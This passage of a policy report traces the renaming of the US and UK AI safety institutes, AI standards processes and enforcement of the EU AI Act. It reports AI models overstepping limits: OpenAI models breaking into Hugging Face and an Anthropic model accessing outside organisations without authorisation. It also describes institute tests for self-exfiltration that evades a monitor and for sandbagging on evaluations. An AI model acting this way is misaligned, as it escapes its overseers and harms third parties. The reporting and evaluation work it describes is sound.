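NIST's language changed before the institute's name did. In early March, the agency sent a revised agreement to the institute's consortium of outside organisations, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. Smith (2025) wrote in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias".

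On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would be renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He explained in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The institute had never had the power to censor or regulate anyone, so his criticism fit his objections to Biden's AI policy better than it fit the institute.

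The center stayed inside NIST and continued much of its old work, including using voluntary agreements with developers and testing models for dangerous capabilities. It also became industry's main point of contact in the government for such testing. Lutnick introduced a focus on "demonstrable risks", which remains in place. Under it, the center gives priority to dangers that testers can already show, such as help with a cyberattack, over dangers that may come with later models, such as loss of control, though he did not forbid work on those.

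The largest addition to the center's work was assessing foreign AI. It would examine what adversaries' systems could do, how widely people were adopting foreign systems, and whether adversaries' models contained backdoors or served as channels for "malign foreign influence". It would also assess the state of international competition, a task closer to economic and intelligence analysis than to testing whether a model is dangerous. Kyle had told the British to test models regardless of origin, but Lutnick singled out rivals' models.

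Lutnick had shown an interest in standards before the center was renamed. At his confirmation hearing in January, he praised NIST's scientists and argued for a light-touch approach in which America would set standards "so the world heeds our standards". When he announced the center's new name and longer list of duties in June, he gave no budget or staffing figures.

The action plan Trump had ordered came out in July. Brookings, a Washington think tank, reported that the plan required NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

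### The Network's new name

After the San Diego meeting in December 2025, the Network's members confirmed that it too had changed its name, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. UK government officials explained in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the name reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) quoted the official description of the change as a "re-focus".

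That explains little, because the members had been working on measurement and evaluation since their first joint test. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* mentioned the British institute's change of name, and the American institute's change is at least as relevant. "Safety institutes" had become an awkward label for a network whose two best-known members no longer used the word "safety". British officials did not give this as a reason, so it remains an inference.

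As coordinator, Britain would help shape shared ways of measuring AI. The United States had been the Network's first chair, and the British announcement did not make clear what had happened to that position. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to "lead from the front" but announced no money or powers for the role.

Most members with institutes kept "safety" in the institutes' English names. In December 2025 Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea each had an AI Safety Institute, and Australia had announced one in November. The name of France's institute, INESIA, includes *sécurité*, which can mean safety or security. The EU's AI Office had never used either word in its name, and Kenya had joined the Network without an institute.

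Tech Policy Press' *Shaping AI standards to protect America’s most vulnerable tech innovators* argued that the American center's new mandate put the Network in question, because the center seemed interested in "capture" rather than collaboration. The center stayed in the Network, but NIST's promise to keep advocating American interests there suggests that the concern had some basis.

### Did the narrower remit protect the institutes?

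Some people close to the institutes saw continuity. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a response from Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the American change continued the institute's "core mission under a new name". Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start. A stronger version of this view is that the institutes may have saved their work on the most severe harms, such as biological weapons, by giving up the subjects that divided politicians.

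This is plausible for the American institute. In February 2025 it had no director, most of its staff were easy to dismiss, and the vice president had just mocked worries about safety in front of world leaders. Four months later it had a new name and a longer list of duties. But MacKenzie credited the outcome to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry and the public. Large AI companies had already asked Congress in 2024 to make the institute permanent, so it might have survived even with its old remit.

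The argument is weaker for Britain, where the government was not threatening to close the institute and has increased its funding since its early days. If the new remit helped there, it was by focusing staff on fewer subjects.

Critics took the new names as evidence that priorities had changed. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw the American renaming as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf (2025) feared that British officials would use "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" to approve AI systems for defence before they were ready, and wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships.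 On the day of the renaming, Kyle also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and scientific research. A government unit other than the institute had negotiated the agreement, but the institute's parent ministry was now promoting a company whose models the institute tested.

### The work that followed

British publications after February 2025 give no sign that loss of control received less attention. Within a month, the AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* named developers losing control of highly intelligent systems as one of the risks the institute was working on. *Our Research Agenda*, which the institute published in May, gave the details. Autonomous systems were one of its six risk areas, and the institute's researchers had built 50 tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the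 internet. In one test, the model has to steal a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second model noticing.

The researchers also planned tests for three ways a model might hide what it would do after release. It might misbehave so rarely that a few test runs would miss it, wait until the date suggested that testing was over, or recognise a test and deliberately do badly. None of these requires a human attacker, so studying them would ordinarily count as safety research. The AI Security Institute's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* has a chapter on loss of control, and the government funds outside research on the subject through the Alignment Project, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

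The British institute also kept working on social harms more broadly. Its May agenda included new work on how society would cope with widespread AI use, including overreliance, job losses and markets made unstable by interacting AI agents. Another team studied manipulation. In one of its experiments, people and chatbots played a game in which a detective tried to work out another player's gender by chatting with that player, who was either honest or lying. The team wanted to measure how well a chatbot could pass for human, read people's intentions and deceive them. In April 2026 the institute published research on making models less inclined to flatter their users.

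Bias is not among the six risk areas in the May agenda or the examples of research on the AI Security Institute's *About* page, so the critics were right about bias, which ministers had openly excluded. Defence systems are not one of the six areas either, but Khlaaf's concern about military AI is harder to check because the institute keeps some of its work secret. The institute has close ties to the security services, since its interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

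The criminal misuse team worked with other government departments to write a new set of requests for technical help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from an employer without detection. Some were openly criminal, while others could have had an innocent purpose. The team put them to several models, and another model graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. This showed whether models would comply, but not whether their answers would make a criminal more successful. The team planned further studies comparing people who used AI with people who used only a search engine.

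In the American case, more of the evidence supports the critics. The center's published evaluations of Chinese models covered hacking, biology, safeguards and general ability, rather than whether a model would deceive its overseers or copy itself. But the tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which the institute published under its old name, had covered similar areas. The new mandate changed whose models the center reported on more than which dangers it tested for, at least in public.

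Political content is the exception. While NIST had orders to remove references to misinformation from its risk framework, its AI center was measuring how often DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives and, later, how heavily a Moonshot model censored its answers. Officials had come to treat slanted output as a problem of foreign AI rather than of AI in general.

NIST has not dropped ordinary bias altogether. In 2026 it renamed its AI Safety Consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, and one of the consortium's six working groups is to study the "bias and limitations of generative tools". It is hard to know how much to expect from the group. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, the consortium had grown to about 280 members since 2024, but NIST had published no record of its meetings or achievements.

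## The standards bodies and their AI work, 2023 to 2026

NIST can publish advice on testing AI on its own, but it cannot issue an international standard. Its slide deck *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) distinguishes NIST's voluntary guidelines from formal standards, which experts agree on by consensus and a recognised body approves.

For AI, the main body of that kind is JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), a joint committee of ISO and IEC. It first met in Beijing in April 2018. Its members are countries, each represented by its national standards body. According to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), the committee had 49 participating members, 26 observers and more than 800 experts in September 2025. It had published 40 documents and was working on 61 more.

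### From proposal to publication

ISO (2026) told its committees in May that a single set of rules would cover ISO and IEC work from 5 October 2026. The table shows how a draft progresses under those rules (ISO/IEC, 2026).

| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start. Two-thirds must agree, and at least five must supply experts | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
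| Working draft | A working group writes the text | No separate limit |
| Committee draft | Members send comments until the chair judges that they agree | 8 to 16 weeks per draft |
| Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote, including those outside the committee | 12 weeks |
| Final draft | National bodies vote again, unless the enquiry draft passed and needs no technical changes | 6 weeks |
| Publication | The head office corrects errors and publishes | Up to 6 weeks |

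National bodies, the committee's secretariat, other ISO and IEC committees, and outside organisations with the highest liaison status can all propose a standard. ISO's list of these outside organisations includes IEEE, the International Telecommunication Union, the OECD and the European Commission. They can comment on drafts but cannot vote.

Voting and comments take at least 38 weeks on the usual route, and drafting takes much longer. The head office now cancels any project that has not reached its final vote within 36 months, although a committee can ask for one extension of up to a year for a full standard. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, took more than four years. According to the parent committee, SC 42 set up an advisory group on it in October 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out, approved the project plan in October 2020 and published the standard in December 2023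 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). SC 42 gave even an amendment to its terminology standard a 36-month timetable (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024).

ISO and IEC do not pay the experts, so their employers usually do. An older edition of the ISO/IEC rules counts experts' time and travel, as well as national bodies' spending, among the costs of a standard. The national bodies' dues also fund most of the Geneva offices' work. One ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 proposal form, for guidance on the quality of generative AI's output, lists a proposed project leader with an email address at ABB, an engineering company.

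### Counting the votes on a draft

To pass, an enquiry draft or final draft needs at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. The count excludes abstentions and votes against that come without technical comments.

Suppose 40 participating members vote on a draft about red-teaming, 28 for and 12 against. The draft passes the first test with 70% in favour. Eight other countries also vote, seven for and one against. The total is now 13 votes against out of 48, or 27%, so the draft fails the second test. But if two of the 13 objectors gave no technical reasons, their votes are not counted. The share against is then 11 out of 46, or 24%, and the draft passes.

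If only participating members voted, the second test would always be harder, because it would require three-quarters to be in favour. Each country has one vote, so neither China nor the United States can block a draft alone. In this example, blocking a draft takes 13 countries, all with technical objections. If a draft fails, the committee can revise it and hold another vote, or turn it into a technical specification, a less formal document for subjects still under development.

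### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificates

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its AI work rather than what its AI systems can do. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025) describes it as aligned with the approach of ISO/IEC 27001, the widely used standard for information security.

An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 must adopt an AI policy and make named people responsible for it. It must assess the risks of its systems and their likely effects on people, choose controls, and justify omitting any control on the standard's list. It must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct any problems. An outside certifier can then check this work and issue a certificate. Certifiers had no AI-specific rules of their own until July 2025, when SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42006 on the competence of auditors.

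Suppose the developer of a frontier model obtains a certificate for its chatbot service. The auditor has checked that the company has a risk assessment procedure and that its staff follow it, but not whether the model can take over a simulated company network or how long its safeguards hold against a determined tester. The standard sets no limit on dangerous capabilities and requires no particular test for them, so the company could record a serious risk, accept it and keep its certificate. The company also decides which parts of its business the certificate covers, and might leave out the laboratory where it trains new models.

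The certificate is still useful because a certified company should have records of who approved a release and what they knew, which would help a regulator after an accident. But a government that wants to know what a model can do has to test it.

### NIST's framework and the AI 800 series

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covers much of the same ground, but it is free, voluntary and has no certificate. Its four functions are to govern (assign responsibility for risk), map (work out where a system could do harm), measure (test for that harm) and manage (decide what to do about it). A developer's claim to follow the framework is even weaker evidence about a model than an ISO certificate, because no outside auditor need have checked the claim. NIST has made aligning the framework with international standards a priority, and planned tables matching it to several of them, including the draft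 of ISO/IEC 42001. Companies can use such tables to avoid doing the same work twice.

The AI 800 series is more technical and deals more directly with advanced models. The table also includes some related NIST drafts.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | Managing AI risks in any organisation | Published January 2023; Trump's action plan called for changes in July 2025 |
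| AI 800-1 | Preventing misuse of powerful general models | Second draft, January 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests of language models | First draft; comments closed 31 March 2026 |
| AI 800-3 | Statistical analysis of benchmark results | Published February 2026 |
| AI 200-2 | Designing an evaluation to suit an organisation's own aims | Draft; comments closed 6 October 2026 |
| "Zero draft" on documentation | What developers should publish about models and data | First full draft July 2026; comments closed 16 September 2026 |
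| "Zero draft" on testing | A general framework for testing AI | Outline |

The American center announced AI 800-2, a basis for the Network's best-practice document, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

AI 800-3, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), presents a method for judging how much confidence to place in a benchmark score. The method estimates the difficulty of each question and separates the sources of variation in the results. NIST reports that it was tested on 22 frontier models and three public benchmarks, and that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. This could help an evaluator decide whether a lead of a few points reflects a real difference, but it cannot correct for a benchmark that measures the wrong thing.

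ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes AI 200-2 as a way for organisations to build their own tests from a set of "events", instead of all using the same one. A developer could follow any of these documents carefully and still have a dangerous model, because the documents contain only advice on testing and managing models.

### Europe's harmonised standards and the postponed AI Act

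In the EU, a standard can carry more legal weight. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act, and they gave the job to a joint committee, JTC 21. Its standards cover the act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, according to the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring and education, or built into regulated products. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties and a separate code of practice.

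According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, after CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks that it accurately reflects the law before submitting it for citation in the Official Journal. Companies that follow a cited standard are presumed to comply with the law. Others may comply in different ways, but they must then demonstrate their compliance themselves.

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. In his newsletter, Adam Leon Smith, a British expert who has edited several SC 42 documents, attributed the delay to the complexity of the subject, the standards bodies' limited resources and an already tight timetable. He added that agreement took time because JTC 21 is one of Europe's largest and most diverse standards committees, and that the committee could not simply adopt ISO standards because parts of the AI Act had no equivalent in existing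 international work. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, gives organisations considerable freedom to decide which risks they will accept, while the AI Act sets legal requirements to protect people's health, safety and rights.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the formal vote and publish any draft that did well in the public enquiry, a step they called exceptional and temporary. Comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version. This saved time, but companies may have to work with a text the committee already plans to revise.

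The first result was EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* says the standard was adopted on 12 July 2026, three weeks before most high-risk rules were due to apply, and lists it as in force from 14 October. Companies using the standard gain the presumption of compliance only once it is cited in the Official Journal.

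By then the EU had agreed to postpone the rules. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amending regulation appeared on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The new dates below come from Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

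| Rules | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as employment and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None (new rule) | 2 December 2026 |
| Enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

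The late standards were one reason for the change. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, legislators wanted companies to have standards, common specifications and guidelines before the high-risk requirements applied. The postponement was fair to companies, which would otherwise have had to interpret a complicated law with little help. But slow work in a private committee had helped to delay legal protections for job applicants and students by 16 months. The new deadlines are calendar dates, so further delays to the standards would not move them unless the EU changed the law again.

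### How a British code became a European standard

Supporters of AI institutes hope that the institutes' test methods will eventually become formal standards. The clearest example of a government text becoming a formal standard comes from Britain, though it covers protecting AI systems from attack rather than testing what they can do.

On 31 January 2025 the British government published its voluntary *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*. It wanted the code to lead to a global standard (Lewis Silkin, *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security*, 2025). Less than three months later ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, published a technical specification with 13 principles and 72 requirements (SecurityBrief UK, *ETSI sets global baseline for AI cyber security with new standard*, 2025). ETSI credited its own committee with the specification, but Infosecurity Magazine's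 *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* found that at first glance the text looked indistinguishable from the British code.

The specification then went through consultation and approval as a European standard. The AI Standards Hub, a British project, held a session to help people comment. ETSI published the standard in December 2025 as EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The trade body techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) names the British code as one of the standard's two foundations, along with guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies. Britain now plans to update its code to match the standard.

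The process took 11 months, partly because Britain had already consulted widely on the code in 2024. The standard covers generative AI, but it is not a harmonised standard for the AI Act. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation that the standard supports.

The case shows that a government can quickly get its text adopted abroad if the text is nearly finished and a committee is willing to take it up. It shows less about the institutes, because the code came from the science ministry's cybersecurity work, not from the British institute's evaluations.

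Singapore is trying to do the same with test methods. Two government agencies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and EnterpriseSG, put forward ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers benchmarking and red-teaming of generative AI, in *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). It builds on tools IMDA had developed, including a starter kit for testing applications based on language models. Singapore's AI institute is a separate body, so this is not quite an institute's method either.

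The project is a technical specification still at an early stage, although the agencies called it the first international standard of its kind. ISS's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, an entry in Serbia's standards catalogue, shows it at the proposal stage in June 2025, and the German body DIN's *Artificial intelligence* dates the start of the project to September 2025. In June 2026 ISO still listed it as a newly registered project for which a working group had prepared a draft. If it uses its full 36 months, it will not reach its final vote until September 2028. It covers only systems that take text and produce text, so it would not be enough for testing AI agents.

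The American center has a more direct route through NIST's zero drafts. NIST writes a thorough draft after public consultation, then offers it to a standards body, which may still change it. Under NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft*, the draft on testing would go first to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. However, NIST says this draft will set out general concepts rather than focus on specific test methods. Countries may find it easier to agree on such a draft, but evaluators would still have to choose their own tests.

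### Who runs the ISO/IEC committee

The United States holds the most senior posts in SC 42. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) provides its secretariat, and an American, Wael Diab, has chaired it from the start and will until the end of 2027. ANSI also provides the secretariat of the parent committee, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC JTC 1, Information Technology*. The table counts the 19 posts in the 2025 business plan, including posts in groups that SC 42 shares with other committees.

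| Country | Posts | Responsibilities |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 | Chair, committee manager, data, finance |
| Ireland | 4 | Foundational standards, trustworthiness (two posts), finance |
| Japan | 3 | Uses of AI (two posts), health |
| United Kingdom | 2 | Testing (both joint leaders) |
| China | 1 | Computational approaches |
| Australia, France, Italy, South Africa, Switzerland | 1 each | Certification, language, functional safety |

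China has fewer posts than one might expect given its role in AI development. Chinese experts also used to run the secretariats of two working groups, but no longer do. Ireland, which has no leading AI developer, has as many posts as the United States. The two British posts may matter more than their number suggests, because their holders lead the group drafting Singapore's specification on testing.

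A chair decides when members have reached consensus and whether a draft is ready for a vote. The rules define consensus as the absence of sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned, so the chair has some discretion. But two or more participating members can force a meeting if they disagree with certain decisions, and a chair cannot overrule a ballot. Project leaders and editors must also set aside their national positions. The new rules encourage secretariats to look abroad for chairs, so Diab's successor does not have to be American.

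Comparing who submits proposals is harder, because the business plan counts 17 new projects in a year but doesn't identify the countries that proposed them, though it mentions one from the OECD. An older list of editors gives some idea of who does the drafting. In October 2020 the committee reappointed nine editors for 11 documents. Three were British, two were German, and China, France, India and Japan had one each. Europeans were editing most of those documents. None of the editors was American, although the United States held the chair.

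These numbers do not support the idea that China dominates the committee. They also suggest that the American center's aim of "dominance" in international standards will be hard to achieve there. The United States can influence the agenda and submit well-prepared drafts, but it needs dozens of other countries to vote for them.

### Speed, industry influence and cost

Speed is the most serious problem in setting standards for tests of frontier models. Within two years, the best models went from barely starting the British institute's simulated attack on a company network to finishing it. A committee that started work on a standard for that test in August 2024 could still have been drafting it when the test became too easy to separate the best models.

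NIST's answer to delay is to bring committees a fuller draft at the start, and ISO's is to cancel late projects, but neither removes the months of voting and comment. A better response is to standardize how tests are run, since standards need not contain the tests themselves. Rules about keeping logs, repeating runs and reporting uncertainty will stay useful when the models change, so they suit standards better than any particular set of hacking tasks. Institutes can keep updating the tasks and keep some of them secret.

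Companies can afford to send experts to years of meetings, so they may have too much say in the rules that apply to them. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, has handled a case in which a complainant questioned the Commission about transparency in CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts in JTC 21. NIST also reports that AI standards need many kinds of expertise that standards work usually lacks.

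Countries, not companies, vote on ISO standards, but this is a weaker safeguard against company influence than the voting rules suggest, because a small group writes the text before the vote. SC 42's liaison organisations include Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation, but an outside organisation that cannot pay someone to join the drafting has much less influence. Committees do need people who know how companies build AI systems.

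Poorer countries have the same difficulty. SC 42 reports that a third of its member countries are developing nations, but South Africa is the only African country with a post, and no Latin American country has one. About half of the roughly 250 participants in plenary meetings join online, which saves travel costs but not salaries. ETSI's standards are free to download, but ISO and IEC sell most of theirs. In 2023, SC 42 asked them to make its terminology standard free.

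At the committee's April 2026 meeting, Singapore ran training with ANSI for Southeast Asian countries, and ISO held a workshop for standards bodies and policymakers from 15 countries, mainly on how to apply existing standards. A country that wants to help write a new standard still needs an expert who can spare the time for up to three years of drafting.

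## Laws that give authorities power over developers, 2025 to 2026

An institute that relies on voluntary agreements can lose its access whenever a developer, or the developer's government, changes its mind. Two members of the Network, the EU and South Korea, have laws under which developers must assess their most powerful models and officials can demand information about them. The EU's law is much stronger. By early December 2026, the European Commission had used it to question developers and was reportedly preparing its first formal cases. The Commission had not yet fined anyone under the law, and no compulsory test of a model was publicly known.

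### The EU's duties and the computing threshold

The AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, a year before anyone could enforce them. Developers must keep technical documentation, give useful information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose "systemic risk", according to a guide to the act by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

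A systemic risk is a danger that is specific to the most advanced models, could spread widely and could seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers whose models pose such risks must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. For Llama 3.1 405B, the model in the Network's pilot test, this gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold but well below the 10^26 in Biden's revoked order. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.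 The developer can argue that its model does not belong in the group, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

### What a signatory of the Code of Practice promises

The act gives little detail on how to assess a systemic risk. Independent experts supplied that detail in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Following the code does not prove that a company has obeyed the law, but the Commission has promised to trust signatories more and will mainly check whether they keep to the code.

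*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) begins with a document called a framework. In it, the company divides each risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. The company also describes the protections each tier would require and estimates when its model will reach the next one. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy of the framework.

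The company then assesses each model for four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

A signatory must also look for other systemic risks. American developers that sign therefore have to assess loss of control for the EU, although the American center's mandate does not mention that risk.

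Suppose a company defines its own three tiers of hacking ability. A model in the first tier helps amateurs exploit known flaws, one in the second can take over a small company's network without human help, and one in the third can do so against active defenders. If tests place a new model in the second tier, the company must apply the protections it chose for that tier, leave a safety margin in case its testers underestimated the model, and release it only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Officials may think those protections are too weak, but the chapter sets no numerical limit they can cite.

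By the day it releases a model, a company must send the AI Office a report explaining why it decided to release the model and under what conditions those reasons would no longer hold. The report must also include all the relevant test results, a description of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can look for the kinds of fault the Network found in its joint exercises. Companies must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

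A company must normally involve outside evaluators before it releases a model, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already passed or the company cannot find anyone qualified. After release, it must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and it normally can't delay them from publishing their findings for more than 30 business days. Testers in Britain and the United States have to negotiate such terms with each developer. But the chapter does not reserve this access for government institutes, and the company chooses the evaluators.

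The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for a breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to health, property or the environment. It can send the analysis of causes later.

### Who signed

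Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The European Commission's official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed 21 full signatories by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. No Chinese developer was on the list.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter. According to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), the company called other parts of the act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach. xAI must show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of the code and said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". It must still obey the act, and may face closer questioning about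 how it does so because it did not sign.

The signatures are less of a concession than they seem, because several leading developers already had frameworks with risk tiers, and 16 companies had promised in Seoul in 2024 to set thresholds for unmanageable risks. The EU adopted much of the developers' existing practice and made it harder for them to abandon it.

### The AI Office's powers, advisers and staff

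The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the European Commission confirmed this the next day in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), only the AI Office can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The office also supervises AI products whose provider developed the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

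The office may evaluate a model only when a developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can hire independent experts to do the evaluation. It can require a developer to reduce a risk only after its evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". A developer that refuses access to a model can be fined.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the office. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. If at least 31 members agree, the panel can formally warn the office that a model poses a risk, and the office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. Companies that build on a model can complain about its developer, and people working with developers can report violations in confidence. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist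 at Oxford, became the office's lead scientific adviser.

The office has fewer staff for this work than one might expect given its powers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said the office had 145 staff, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety and compliance teams, those two teams would total 110 people, below the 160 supervisors that the think tank Pour Demain recommended for 2030.

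National regulators, which enforce most of the act's other rules, were even less prepared. Gao reported that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact points for market surveillance.

### From the first questions to the first cases

The office's first formal requests, in August 2026, included extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright but did not say which companies had received them (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). According to a Chinese legal commentary, Zhang's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), the recipients were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and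 more than 30 others.

In October it emerged that some of the questions were about particular incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews story, describes two of them, the break-in at Hugging Face by two OpenAI models and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had voluntarily disclosed documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August round.

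That step is the clearest example so far of the difference between legal and voluntary access. The AI Office could ask under a law that allows fines for refusing to answer or for misleading it, while an institute without legal powers could only have asked again.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the office was preparing its first formal cases, against OpenAI and Anthropic. The cases could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), which relays the Bloomberg story. Zhang lists Meta's Muse Spark among the models that broke into outside systems during tests, but the reports of the planned cases name only OpenAI and Anthropic.

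The Commission had already investigated generative AI under another law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. In January 2026, it opened a case under that act against X over sexualised images made with Grok (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

### The dispute over unreleased models

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the summer's incidents. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Zhang argues that a developer could therefore lose control of a dangerous model during internal tests without breaching any of the duties that apply to released models. Zhang also cites security experts who found that OpenAI's staff had noticed unusual communications by the model in May and let training continue. If so,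 a regulator could have intervened most usefully before any release.

The exclusion may not apply to Sol, one of the two OpenAI models, because Stan calls it the company's flagship. The duty to notify the Commission can also begin during training. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code's safety and security chapter, which covers a model's whole life, including development before release. But the office can fine a company only for breaking the act, so a promise in the code will not help the office much if the act does not apply.

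The same limit affects models that a company keeps out of Europe. The AI Office has authority over developers that place a model on the EU market, directly or inside a product. A company that uses its best model only in its own laboratories in California may have very few obligations to the office. The British institute could have more access in this case, because it might be able to examine the model if the company agreed.

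### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. It supports the AI industry and imposes duties on companies. The safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The implementing decree adds conditions about how advanced and how risky the system is. When the act took effect, officials said no existing system met them all.

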